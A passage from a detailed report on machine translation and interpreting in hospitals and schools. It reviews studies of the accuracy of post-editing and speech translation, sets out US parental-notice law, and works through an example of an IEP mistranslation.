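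A reassuring score is a poor reason to send a translation, as a trial with doctors shows. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave 65 doctors who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, along with Chinese versions from Google Translate. The doctors decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a label based on a quality score or a back-translation.

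The labels led to better decisions overall, on a measure that penalised confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, while back-translation made no clear difference. Yet back-translation was much better at stopping dangerous errors. Bilingual doctors had rated the Chinese translation of one sentence, about starting the patient on two antibiotics, as highly risky. Of the doctors who saw the back-translation, 94% refused to hand over the Chinese translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%. The labels had marked two of the nine potentially harmful translations as consistent with the English. The doctors still had more confidence in the labels, which they rated 2.6 out of 5, than in the back-translations, which they rated 1.6.

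An official who can't read the target language should back-translate any important message, preferably with different software, and compare every number with the original. A low quality score is a good reason to hold a message back, but a high score or a back-translation with no apparent errors does not make it safe to send one that could seriously harm someone if mistranslated.

### What a translator adds

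American hospitals must have a qualified translator review critical machine translations, usually by post-editing, which means correcting the machine's text. In the fullest study of post-editing, Brewster's team took 20 discharge instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had typed in English. The instructions averaged 75 words and were written at roughly a late high school reading level. For each of six languages, the team obtained three versions: ChatGPT-4o's first answer to a simple request, the same answer corrected by a professional linguist, and a different professional's translation from scratch.

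Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, all bilingual, scored the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. Six to eight of them worked on each language.

| Language | Machine alone, compared with professional | Post-edited, compared with professional | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally worse | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
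| Armenian | Much worse | Better | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Generally worse | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much worse | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |

In Armenian, the machine translation scored 2.4 for overall quality, the professional translation 3.6 and the post-edited version 3.9. Raters preferred the unedited machine translation in only 5% of the Armenian comparisons. Across all comparisons, they preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Perhaps post-editing did so well because both a machine and a person had worked on the text, while the professional had worked alone.

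Post-editing a machine translation took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. It saved a lot of time in every language except Armenian, where the difference was less than two minutes and could be due to chance. Armenian editors presumably had to rewrite much of the draft. A hospital that uses its Spanish results to budget for post-editing will therefore run short of translators' time in languages that the software handles badly.

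These minutes don't include the time a document waits in a queue, which is most of the delay when a translation takes several days. Faster editing will get a sheet to a patient before discharge only if a translator is free when the doctor finishes typing.

The study was limited to 20 texts, one translation company and a model from 2024, and the raters agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian. The raters could also refer to the English text, unlike a parent who knows no English. Still, the result is encouraging for any office that has assumed it must choose between a fast translation and a good one.

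### How reviewers miss fluent errors

The Somali result is less encouraging than the overall scores. ChatGPT's Somali translations were among its worst, yet editing them took only 3.9 minutes a sheet, about a third of the time spent on Armenian. The edited Somali scored lower than the professional translation on adequacy and fluency, though both scores were still high and the other ratings were similar. This could be because a single editor worked fast, or because the editing was too light and left in sentences that needed rewriting.

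A fluent draft is easy to edit too lightly. Someone who reads the translation before the English already has a sensible meaning in mind, and may miss places where the two differ. Professionals are far better at spotting errors than the museum visitors were, but *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) suggests that some types of error survive their editing too. In specialised texts that translators had corrected, the most common remaining errors were in complex noun phrases, such as "housing benefit overpayment recovery notice". These were also the most common errors in the raw output of eTranslation, the European Commission's system, though we can't tell from this ranking how many errors the translators removed. Radiologists face the same problem. *Fluent but not fail-safe*, a study of radiology reports that software had translated from German into English, concludes that the reports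 still need expert review.

Highlighting doubtful words may help a translator, who, unlike most officials, can read them. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional post-editors. How much the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people and by software differed only modestly in their effect, so more accurate software would probably not change much.

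Professional translations can contain serious errors too. In the Seattle study, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translations had at least one error that could affect care in 20 of 34 Chinese sheets and 11 of 34 Somali ones. Machine translations had such errors in 33 of the 34 Somali sheets. These results strongly support using human translators for Somali, and give fair support for having a second reader when a mistake could kill someone.

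Reviewers can guard against missing errors by reading each English sentence before its translation, and by making a separate pass for numbers, negatives, conditions such as "if you have a fever", and sentences that appear in only one version. A manager can test whether this works by using Oksanen's method and planting errors in practice sheets. If a reviewer misses a deleted "not", the manager learns of a weakness that years of approved letters would not have revealed. Planted errors should never go into a real document, where one might slip through.

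### Who is qualified

A reviewer needs to know the subject as well as both languages. Oksanen cites an international standard for product instructions, IEC/IEEE 82079-1, which recommends that reviewers be translators who are fluent in both languages, native speakers of the target language and familiar with the product. In public services, the equivalent is familiarity with the medicine, court procedure or benefit, whose terms a literary translator may not know.

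Interpreters are not automatically qualified to check a written translation. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* notes that medical translators have separate training in written documents. An interpreter on the ward may write the language well, but the hospital should test their writing before relying on it.

A colleague who once lived in Madrid for a year is a riskier reviewer than one who knows no Spanish, because they may approve a bad letter with more confidence. In the museum study, visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident, but knowing some Spanish was not enough to protect them from misleading translations. A reviewer also needs paid time and the authority to stop a letter, because a nurse who checks translations between patients will be under pressure to approve them.

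### Too few reviewers, or none

When a translator has time to check only part of a translation, software can suggest where to begin. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by how much of the original wording was lost in back-translation. Checking the riskiest fifth would have found 67.1% of the errors that a panel had judged major. A score that depended mostly on how novel the source text was would have found 71.0%, and largely the same errors. The researchers had deliberately filled the sample with risky sentences, which made the ranking easier. Even so, about a third of the major errors were in the other four-fifths, so a ranking like this cannot justify sending out the rest unread.

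For some languages an office will have no human reviewer. A second language model will review any language on request, but it may not be a reliable substitute. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) tested this in Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, by having two systems correct machine translations from English. Google's open model Gemma left 71.5% of the translations unchanged, and a small version of NLLB left 48.0% unchanged. Gemma's version matched the human correction exactly in only 4.0% of cases, and NLLB's in 2.5%. Exact matching is a strict test, because two good translators seldom choose identical words, and stronger models may do better.

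In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), the models revising human translators' drafts had the opposite fault. They rewrote 87% to 99% of the passages, whereas human editors changed 52%. An official who cannot read the language learns almost nothing from either result, because a model that changes nothing may have missed the errors and one that changes nearly everything will alter correct sentences.

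Native speakers without a translator's qualification can help check standard texts that contain no personal details. For a human back-translation, the office can ask a speaker who has not seen the English to explain, in English, what the text asks the reader to do. The speaker can also point out sentences that make no sense or sound rude. It is better to ask two speakers separately and pay them for their time. They cannot vouch for legal or medical terms, but they can catch a letter that sends people to the wrong entrance or appears to demand an address.

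A letter about one person's illness or debts is too private for this. Instead, an interpreter bound by confidentiality can explain the English letter to the reader by telephone, and the reader can write down the dates and doses in their own words. For longer or repeated texts, a translator in another city can review a document online as well as one on site could, and several hospitals can share the cost of a reviewed Tigrinya sheet.

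If none of this is possible and the message cannot wait, the office should cut it to the few sentences that matter and back-translate each one with two different programs. It should check the numbers in the translation against the original, then send the translation alongside the English with a warning that no translator has checked it.

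## Interpreting a live conversation

A translator who is unsure about a letter can set it aside and ring a colleague, but software interpreting in a consulting room has to respond while the patient waits. It also has to work out what words the patient said.

### From speech to speech

Most interpreting software runs three programs in sequence. The first two, described in *MCAT* (2025), are a speech recogniser that turns the sound into text in the same language and a translation system that turns that text into the other language. The third reads the translation aloud in a synthetic voice.

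Suppose a doctor asks a Spanish-speaking patient how long she has felt unwell. She answers "Llevo dos semanas cansada" ("I have been tired for two weeks"), but a trolley rattles past and the speech recogniser writes "casada" ("married"). The translation program correctly translates the text it receives, and the speech program clearly reads out "I have been married for two weeks." Only the recogniser made a mistake, but the doctor has lost a symptom. She may notice, because the answer does not fit her question. A few minutes later she says "Take fifteen milligrams at night", the recogniser writes "fifty", and the patient hears "cincuenta" ("fifty"). This error is harder to notice because the sentence sounds normal.

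*PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese, found that most wrongly substituted words in speech recognition came from systematic confusion between similar sounds. Translation systems learn mainly from clean text, so they work badly when the speech recogniser makes errors.

If the device shows the recognised words on a screen, the doctor can easily check her own half of the conversation in English and correct an error such as "fifty". Because she can't read words like "casada" in the patient's language, recognition errors in the patient's half are much harder for her to catch.

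The newer design is a single model trained to translate speech in one language directly into speech in the other. In Spanish, "Tomó la pastilla" can be a statement ("You took the pill") or a question, depending on the speaker's intonation. A speech recogniser has to record the difference with a question mark, whereas a single model can use the intonation itself. However, a single model may not produce a transcript for the doctor to check.

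Test results differ on whether single models or chains translate better. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), the single model Qwen3-Omni scored 0.880 on COMET when translating into English, while two chains scored 0.861 and 0.852. The single models also sounded far more natural when translating out of English, with estimated ratings of 4.32 and 3.65 out of 5, compared with 2.66 and 2.41 for the chains. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which covers several accents in Nigerian languages, also found that single models consistently did better. But *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) found that chains did much better than every system working directly from audio when the speech was full of hesitations.

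This may be because a chain depends on its recogniser, which is likely to be weak in languages with few recordings to train on. Where the recogniser is good, the chain benefits from a strong text translator. A hospital should therefore choose by testing products on its own patients' languages and accents, whichever design the supplier uses.

### Why talk is harder than text

People hesitate, change direction and leave sentences unfinished, especially when they are frightened or in pain. Doctors do it too. In one recorded passage, a doctor goes from a possible cyst behind the knee to blood clots, infection, swelling and blood tests in more or less a single sentence, where a letter would use a separate sentence for each.

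Accents cause problems for speech recognition even when no translation is needed. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) reports that English-speaking patients in Rotherham had to visit their surgery in person because its automated telephone receptionist could not reliably process their speech. Software trained largely on Standard Arabic is likely to do worse with a patient speaking Moroccan Arabic, and children's speech adds further difficulties.

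Several people may talk at once. If a husband answers "no" while his wife is still saying "sometimes", the software has to separate the voices and attach each answer to the right person. *DASHA* (2026), a study of medical conversations that mix Hindi and English, explains that when programs run in a chain, later ones cannot recover what an earlier one lost by crediting a remark to the wrong speaker or failing to recognise a medical term. Mixing languages is normal among bilingual people, and a device set to "Hindi" may not handle the English half of a sentence.

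Delay is another problem. LingualAI, an interpreting app that the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston built for its own clinics, took an average of 9.7 seconds to process each message. Its developers consider this short enough for smooth conversation in turns. But over a consultation with 40 turns, it adds up to about six and a half minutes of waiting, and ten seconds is a long silence for a patient who has just asked whether a lump is cancer. A human interpreter working in turns also takes time, but can start speaking almost as soon as the speaker stops.

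### What an interpreter does besides converting words

An interpreter who was not sure whether a patient said "cansada" or "casada" would ask her. If the patient nodded when told the dose but looked confused, the interpreter could tell the doctor that the patient might not have understood. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, a study of heart and lung clinics, reports promising results from software but warns against replacing interpreters, partly because interpreters also clarify medical information, deal with cultural differences and help patients take part.

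According to the Southern Trust's *Interpreting & Translation*, Northern Ireland's health service has more than 200 professionally trained interpreters, who follow a code of ethics, keep what they hear confidential and are available at any time, free of charge to patients. Interpreters also have a duty to be impartial, so they should not soften a diagnosis, add advice or take the family's side.

Software can do some of this. It has no stake in a family quarrel, which is an advantage over using a relative. Confidentiality depends on where the recording goes and who may use it, so a hospital's contract with a supplier matters, and a free app on a nurse's own phone usually comes with no such contract. Software is weakest at asking for clarification. LingualAI's developers designed it to monitor its own confidence and bring in a human interpreter when confidence is low, but their trial did not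 test this. A speech recogniser can also give a wrong word a high confidence score, particularly when the word makes a sensible sentence.

### Google Translate against interpreters in six languages

The most informative comparison using real clinical speech is *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in March. The researchers, at Georgia State University, took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of outpatient visits, keeping every "um" and false start. One of them read each passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, and qualified medical interpreters worked from recordings of the same passages. Professional translators who had not seen the original then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician judged whether the errors mattered medically without knowing which version was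 which.

The app's version was clinically wrong in 28 of 84 cases (33.3%) and the interpreters' in 4 (4.8%).

| Language | App: clinically wrong, of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

One doctor told a patient to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache". The translation was "If you don't have a headache every morning". In another passage, a disease in which the body attacks itself was translated as "self-prevention". The clinician let some errors pass, such as "swelling" for "cyst".

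The test was hard on the app because the passages averaged 78.5 words, about half a minute of speech, and anyone trained to use such a device would stop much sooner. It was easy in other ways, since a researcher read the passages aloud in place of the doctors and no patient spoke, so the app never had to recognise the speech of a frightened person with an unfamiliar accent. Fourteen passages per language are too few to rank Burmese against Swahili, and for both languages the paper reports more clinical errors than linguistic ones without explaining why.

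The interpreters had completed only four-week courses, and none had national certification. The Amharic interpreter made linguistic errors in nine passages, compared with six for the app, so a hospital should test its interpreters as well as its software.

By the formula given earlier, an app that is wrong in 14% of passages, as in Spanish, is better than no help unless a wrong passage does more than six times as much harm as a correct one does good. At the Burmese rate of 57%, the app is better than no help only if a wrong passage does less than three-quarters as much harm as a correct one does good. This makes a reasonable case for using a free app on long speeches in an emergency for Spanish, but a very poor one for Burmese.

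### A purpose-built app in Houston

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia et al., 2026) tested the Houston app under easier conditions. Native speakers acted out three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, in English and Spanish. The app and two certified interpreters each translated both sides of the conversation. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5 without being told whether the app or an interpreter was translating, although the app's synthetic voice may have revealed it.

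With a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 points, the app passed on terminology (0.07 behind the interpreters), meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14). It failed on clarity (0.50) and fluency (1.13). When the researchers narrowed the margin to 0.20 and used only the first two scenarios, it passed only on terminology. The clinicians also agreed only modestly with one another, so results close to the margin deserve little weight.

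Poor delivery is a medical problem if the listener cannot follow it, and it can also weaken a doctor's attempt to be kind. The app's rhythm was stiff and mechanical when it read out a reassurance that swelling would go down over the next few weeks.

The developers conclude that the app conveys core medical meaning reliably, and this holds for scripted Spanish and English in good recordings. The recordings had no background noise or interruptions, which made speech recognition easier. Singh's team list noise, accents and unfinished sentences as likely sources of error in real use, and say that testing in live, unscripted visits is essential. They also cite a recent study of three commercial apps, none of which proved suitable for safe two-way conversation between clinicians and patients.

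### Hospitals already using it

Monash Health, which runs more than 250 services in south-east Melbourne, is developing an AI translation tool with the health software company Heidi. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, it is testing the tool in consultations and on wards, at first in ten common languages. About 45% of its patients speak a language other than English at home. Professional interpreters will continue to work there, especially in complex care and sensitive conversations. The June report on the trial's launch has no results. The most useful figures will be the rate of serious errors in each language and how often staff had to switch to an interpreter, which a satisfaction survey can't measure.

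Northern Ireland has longer experience. The Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) describes handheld translators at the emergency departments of Craigavon Area and Daisy Hill hospitals and at local GP practices. The devices handle up to 108 languages, while the region's interpreters cover 33. Staff use them when a patient arrives without an interpreter or when they can't find one in time, so that a first consultation can go ahead instead of being cancelled. The Trust's *Two projects shortlisted for European awards* (2025) still described the devices as for use when interpreters are unavailable.

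The trust's conference poster, *Addressing the impact of language barriers in Health and Social care* (2025), gives the results of a user survey. All respondents found the device easy to use, 95% thought it improved contact with patients, and 67% had no difficulties with it. The poster does not give the number of respondents. The survey also did not measure accuracy, and a person who received a fluent mistranslation might well report that the device was easy to use.

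Success in an emergency department would not show that AI translation can succeed in most places, although Emerson (2026) argues that it would in *Lost in translation*, a December newspaper column on health care in Northern Ireland. Emergency staff ask short, predictable questions, can examine the patient and often have no alternative for the first few minutes. A psychiatrist assessing a patient's state of mind has only the patient's words to go on and can usually book an interpreter. Police interviews and testimony differ even more from emergency care because the exact words may become evidence.

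### The argument over emergencies

Machine interpreting is useful when staff need to understand someone at once. In the BBC's *Translation tech tackles health language barriers*, a Romanian-born receptionist in Craigavon who speaks no Polish describes learning through a translation device that a Polish patient was worried about chest pain. An interpreter would have taken several minutes to pass this on, which is too long to wait when a patient has chest pain. The department's lead nurse says that it still uses interpreters in person and by phone, and turns to the device when they are stretched. Patients often find even imperfect machine interpreting reassuring, according to Kokorelias and colleagues.

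Interpreters can reply that "chest pain" is easy to translate. Staff then need to know when the pain started, what the patient has taken and whether she is allergic to anything, and any wrong answer could kill her. Staff are also poor judges of whether the machine is working. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live machine interpreting in which health professionals felt they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

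Those dangers are a reason to limit what the machine does in the first minutes and to have an interpreter on the line before the questions get harder. But the receptionist can use the device while she calls for an interpreter, so the dangers are a weak reason to leave her guessing.

Interpreters object more broadly that a stopgap tends to become permanent. The price difference makes this plausible. Singh's team put the running cost of a ten-minute conversation at three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. Waterford News & Star's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026) shows that a large Dublin hospital is already looking for a technical solution. *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting* (2026), by a conference interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations, describes a client who insisted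 on AI and another organiser's event where the AI got names and places wrong and could not follow strong accents. That organiser's clients asked for human interpreters the next time.

The worry about budgets may still be justified, even though the blogger has an income to protect, heard about that event second-hand and was writing about conferences, where people speak for long stretches and pay for a good service. A hospital can address the worry by publishing how often staff used the device, how often they asked for an interpreter and how long they waited. If use of the device rises while requests for interpreters fall, the device has become the regular service instead of a stopgap.

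Some hospitals avoid having to choose between free machine interpreting and a long wait for an interpreter. Digital Health's *Doncaster and Bassetlaw pilots communication app for patients* describes an English hospital trust's year-long pilot of CardMedic, an app with thousands of ready-made scripts in many languages and a connection to live interpreters in more than 200. Using a script removes the risk that speech recognition will turn a nurse's "fifteen" into "fifty". Patients can answer many of the scripted questions by nodding or pointing.

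### Using a machine until an interpreter arrives

The trials suggest an order of work for a nurse or receptionist who has to use a device.

1. Request an interpreter first, by phone or video, giving the exact language and dialect. Under the American rules that apply to health care, software generally cannot be the only means of communication for consent, treatment decisions or discharge planning, as Singh and colleagues point out.

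2. Open by telling the patient that a machine is interpreting, that it makes mistakes, and that she can ask for a person at any time. A translator can prepare and record this opening in the clinic's main languages.

3. Find the quietest spot available and let one person speak at a time. Each turn should contain one short sentence with one question or instruction, so "Do you take any medicines?" and "Are you allergic to any?" are separate turns. Read your own words on the screen before the patient acts on them, and write doses and times down in figures.

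4. Ask the patient to repeat each important point in her own words. Feinberg's team recommend this even with human interpreters. Her answer comes back through the same machine, which may distort it again, so part of the check should avoid speech altogether. She can hold up the tablets that she will take tonight or point to the hour on a clock.

5. Stop and wait for the interpreter when an answer does not fit the question, when the patient twice repeats something back wrongly, or when she looks confused, becomes distressed or asks for a person. Do the same if a relative starts answering for her, if the screen shows the wrong language, or if the conversation turns to consent, a serious diagnosis or a new medicine. If treatment cannot wait, go on with the shortest possible questions and keep the call open.

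When the interpreter joins, the nurse should go back over the symptoms, allergies and medicines, because a translation error from the first few minutes may already be in the notes. The record should also state which answers were translated by machine, so that the next doctor knows to ask again if one looks wrong.

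## Schools: talking with parents and teaching newcomers

Schools use much the same translation software as clinics. They use it to tell parents things such as how to register a child, when to come to a meeting or what help the school proposes for a disability, and to help newly arrived pupils follow lessons on topics such as fractions or photosynthesis. An accurate translation is all parents need, since nobody expects them to improve their English by reading school messages. Pupils also have to learn English, and translation gives them a way to avoid it.

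The United States has 5.3 million pupils who are still learning English, more than a tenth of its school-age population, according to *Using AI Tools to Enhance Language Learning for Emergent Multilingual Learners* (2025) from the NEA, the country's largest teachers' union. About half of general-education teachers told the research organisation RAND that they felt unprepared or only somewhat prepared to teach these pupils, Chalkbeat's *Teachers lean on AI to help English learners* reports.

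### What American schools must tell parents

Two federal laws add specific duties to the general ones under civil-rights law. The first, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, governs much of the federal money that schools receive. *§ 200.61 Parents' right to know*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the notices it requires. A district that spends this money on a language programme must tell parents within 30 days of the start of the school year that it has identified their child as an English learner. If it identifies the child later, it must tell them within two weeks of placing the child in the programme. It must also hold regular meetings for these parents.

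*Parents Right-to-Know*, a district's copy of the statute, lists what a school must explain in its notice to parents when it places a child in an English-language programme, including why it chose the child, how well the child knows English and how it tested that. Parents can take the child out of the programme, as NUSD's *Info for Limited English Proficient Parents/Guardians* tells families in that district. The State of New Jersey's *Parental Notification Requirements* asks for the notice to be in a language the parents understand "to the extent practicable". Most of the notice is the same for every family, so a reviewed template with blanks works well.

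The second law, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), guarantees special education to children with disabilities. Before a school starts, changes or refuses such help, it must send the parents a written notice. eCFR's *§ 300.503 Prior notice by the public agency; content of notice* requires the notice to describe the decision, the reasons for it, the assessments behind it and the options the school rejected. The school must write it in the parent's native language "unless it is clearly not feasible to do so". If that language has no written form, the school must have the notice translated aloud, make sure the parent understands it, and keep written evidence of both.

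The law is weaker on the plan itself, the individualised education programme (IEP). eCFR's *§ 300.320 Definition of individualized education program* and the sections after it require the school to do whatever is necessary for parents to understand the IEP meeting, including hiring an interpreter, and to give them a free copy of the plan. They do not expressly require the school to translate that copy, so parents who hear the plan explained in Spanish can still receive it only in English.

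Some places require more. The District of Columbia requires written material for the meeting in the parent's language where feasible, and its education agency, OSSE (2024), has ruled on a complaint that a school had not translated a draft IEP and assessment reports before the meetings. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 392-172A-05001* requires districts to tell parents in advance, in their own language, that interpreting is free. The advocacy group Disability Rights Wisconsin, in its *FAQ* (2026), lists IEP paperwork among the things schools must communicate in the parent's language.

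Translation software makes it harder for a district to argue that translating a notice is "not practicable" or "not feasible", because a district that could never find a Pashto translator can now have a Pashto draft in a minute. But both laws are meant to ensure that the parent understands, and a draft from software that nobody has tested in that language may not achieve that. Having an interpreter read the notice aloud by telephone is usually better, and the IDEA rule already accepts this method for unwritten languages.

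### One sentence from an IEP

Suppose a speech therapist works with seven-year-old Mateo for half an hour every Tuesday and Thursday. His new plan contains this line: "Speech services will change from 30 minutes biweekly, direct, to 30 minutes monthly, consult." A fluent Spanish translation might be "Los servicios del habla cambiarán de 30 minutos quincenales, directos, a 30 minutos mensuales, en consulta."

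"Biweekly" can mean either twice a week or once every two weeks. The school meant twice a week, but "quincenales" means only once every two weeks. "Consult" is school shorthand for a therapist who advises the teacher and no longer sees the child. "Consulta" is also the ordinary Spanish word for a doctor's appointment, so Mateo's mother will probably expect an appointment for Mateo. Over a school year of 36 weeks, or about nine months, the two readings compare like this:

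| | What the school means | What the mother understands |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 36 hours of therapy a year | 9 hours of therapy a year |
| Proposed | None, though the therapist advises his teacher | About 4.5 hours of therapy a year |

She thinks the school is halving a small service, but it is ending a large one. The usual checks would not help much. Translating the Spanish back into English may well turn "quincenales" into "biweekly" and "consulta" into "consultation", which matches the original. A check of the numbers would find 30 and 30 in both versions. A translator who knows special education would ask the school what it meant by "biweekly" and so avoid the error.

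The easier remedy is to write out the details in full in English, for example: "A speech therapist now works with Mateo alone for 30 minutes every Tuesday and 30 minutes every Thursday, in the speech room. From 11 January 2027 she will stop working with Mateo. She will advise his teacher for 30 minutes once a month." The school already has these details, because the IDEA rules require a plan to give the starting date, frequency, location and duration of each service.

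Legal terms also need to be put into plain language before translation. "Procedural safeguards" are the parent's rights to object to a decision, but a literal translation may sound like security measures. "Your rights, and how to challenge this decision" is less likely to be misread.

Mateo's mother may then have to sign. Federal rules require written consent before a school first assesses a child or first provides special education, but only the notice for most later changes. In California, parents must agree before a school can carry out a plan, as LAist's *New law moves toward better translation of special ed documents* explains. The U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.9 Consent* defines consent to mean that the school has told the parent everything relevant in her native language, and that she understands and agrees in writing.

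A signature under the faulty Spanish fails that test, so she would have a strong argument that she never consented. But she would first have to discover the error, perhaps months later when Mateo mentions that he never sees the therapist. She may then withdraw her consent, but that does not undo what the school has already done. Before she signs anything, whoever holds the meeting should therefore ask her, through an interpreter, to say what will change for Mateo in January.

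### Months of waiting

The argument for using software on these documents is that parents wait a long time for them. In the LAist story, a mother in Long Beach whose son has Down syndrome and autism sometimes waited six or seven months for a Spanish version. Schools review an IEP at least once a year, so in those cases she had the plan in her own language for only about half the time before the next review. The wait also delayed new services for her son, because she was slower to approve them. A mother in Santa Clara County, whose husband speaks only Spanish, waited three or four months.

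California lawmakers considered a 30-day deadline and dropped it. The law they passed requires the state to put an IEP template online in the ten most common languages after English by 1 January 2027. A template can give every district the same Spanish translation of "consult", but it leaves blanks for the details about each child, where a change like Mateo's will appear.

San Francisco has tried to shorten the wait by translating less at first. Under SFUSD's *Special Education Assessment Report Translation*, the district has since September 2026 begun with eight sections of each assessment report:

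- student and family information
- the reason for referral
- evaluation methods
- background information
- interviews and observations
- the summary of findings
- the review of eligibility
- recommendations

Parents who have read these can ask for the rest. Staff must also arrange an interpreter for the meeting about the report, and the district still translates IEPs in full.

Translating the findings and recommendations first is sensible, since a parent can use them to prepare for the meeting. But English-speaking parents receive the full report without asking, while a Spanish-speaking mother has to know that there is more to request. She may not guess that a page of individual test scores contradicts the summary. The district could help by translating the headings of the remaining sections.

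Software could shorten the wait further. A machine translation on the day of the meeting would clearly help a family that would otherwise have nothing for four months, provided that nobody asks them to sign it. An interpreter could explain each change in services by telephone, and a translator could correct the text before the family signs. In Brewster's hospital study, correcting a draft was quicker than translating from scratch, though an IEP is far longer than a discharge sheet and has its own jargon.

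Schools also use AI to draft the English text of students' individualized education programs (IEPs). *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes districts that do this. If software both drafts and translates a plan, a teacher should approve the English sentence by sentence before it is translated, because even a perfect translation will leave out any service missing from the draft.

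### Meetings, front desks and children who interpret

Under guidelines that the Auburn School District in Washington State published in March 2024, staff book an interpreter for any meeting arranged in advance and use a telephone interpreter for short but essential conversations. They may use an app when a parent comes to the office to collect a child or ask about a timetable. They may send out machine-translated newsletters if they attach the English and a cover page about the limits of machine translation. Anything about legal matters, health or a pupil's behaviour needs a professional. Staff also look up which language a family prefers, because many families who speak another language at home would rather deal with the school in English.

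The guidelines require professional translations of critical messages only for languages that at least 5% of the school community uses, which leaves out the smallest groups. In a school of 600 pupils, the threshold is 30, so ten Tigrinya speakers would fall below it, even though software does badly in Tigrinya. A district with a threshold like this should apply it only to languages in which its software has passed a test.

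Other districts rely more on devices. *Schools Turn to AI Translation Tools to Support English Learners* (Coffey, 2025) describes a Virginia district that uses translating eyeglasses mostly when parents enrol a child. Charlotte County, Florida, has used a two-screen translation device in meetings with parents since 2023, and its number of English learners has grown from about 100 in 2001 to more than 800 (EdTech Magazine, 2025). Devices suit registration fairly well because the questions are predictable and the clerk can ask for documents. A meeting about a child's progress can unexpectedly turn to a suspected disability, so staff should have an interpreter's number ready.

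Poor human interpreting is also a risk. The Long Beach mother complained of interpreters who summarised quickly and sometimes had no certificate. Disability Rights Wisconsin tells parents they can ask to stop a meeting if the interpreter is summarising, and resume it once the school has found a trained one. It adds that staff may not know the interpreting is poor unless a parent tells them.

Using the pupil as interpreter is the worst arrangement. KCUR's *Kansas City schools shouldn't rely on kids to translate for parents* (2023) objects to the practice, and NUSD tells parents that schools may not ask students, siblings, friends or untrained staff to interpret. A twelve-year-old interpreting a teacher's report that he has missed eleven lessons has an incentive to leave out the number. Even a child who interprets honestly may have to tell her mother that her brother might be autistic. An app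 is better than the child for a question at the front desk, but neither is adequate for a disciplinary hearing.

Some evidence suggests that translated messages help pupils a little. The company TalkingPoints sells a platform that lets teachers and parents write to each other in their own languages. Evidence for ESSA, a site that reviews school programmes, reports a study in a large city district that compared changes in pupils' test scores with and without the platform. Maths scores in grades 3 to 8 rose by 0.08 standard deviations more with the platform, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. English scores rose by 0.04 more, which could be chance. The platform also gives teachers advice on working with families, so the study cannot isolate the effect of translation.

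TalkingPoints' own report, *New Study*, compares users with non-users in the 2020–21 and 2021–22 school years and links the platform to 12% higher attendance and 43% fewer suspensions. Parents who answered a teacher's messages in the pandemic were probably more involved already, and attendance in those years was abnormal everywhere, so these larger figures deserve less weight than the test scores.

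### Pupil records

An IEP may contain a diagnosis, test scores and details of family life. eCFR's *§ 300.610 Confidentiality* requires the government to protect such data under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the main federal law on pupil records. That law lets a school share records with a contractor without asking parents only if, among other conditions, the contractor does work that staff would otherwise do, the school controls how the contractor uses the records, and the contractor uses them only for that work. A district can put those terms in a contract with a translation company, but a teacher who pastes an IEP into a free chatbot at home has no such contract.

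In *Can Schools Trust AI to Translate for Non-English-Speaking Parents?*, Klein (2026) names privacy and accuracy as the main challenges, and experts in Peetz Stephens's article warn that AI-written plans can breach privacy laws. Removing a student's name may not be enough to hide their identity, because "a nine-year-old at Lincoln Elementary with Rett syndrome" may describe only one child. If a teacher replaces the name with "the student", the software has to choose masculine or feminine forms in Spanish, and somebody must correct any wrong ones when the name goes back in.

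Classroom devices raise the same issue with recordings of children's voices. Before buying a device, a school should ask how long the company keeps the recordings and whether it uses them to train software.

### Following a lesson

About a third of the 22 pupils in Madison Weidner's first-grade class in New York receive help with English. Coffey describes how the class uses four handheld translators. One child speaks into the device, and a classmate hears the words in English. One girl who spoke English well but struggled with story problems in maths became proficient after she began using a translation button in the lesson software.

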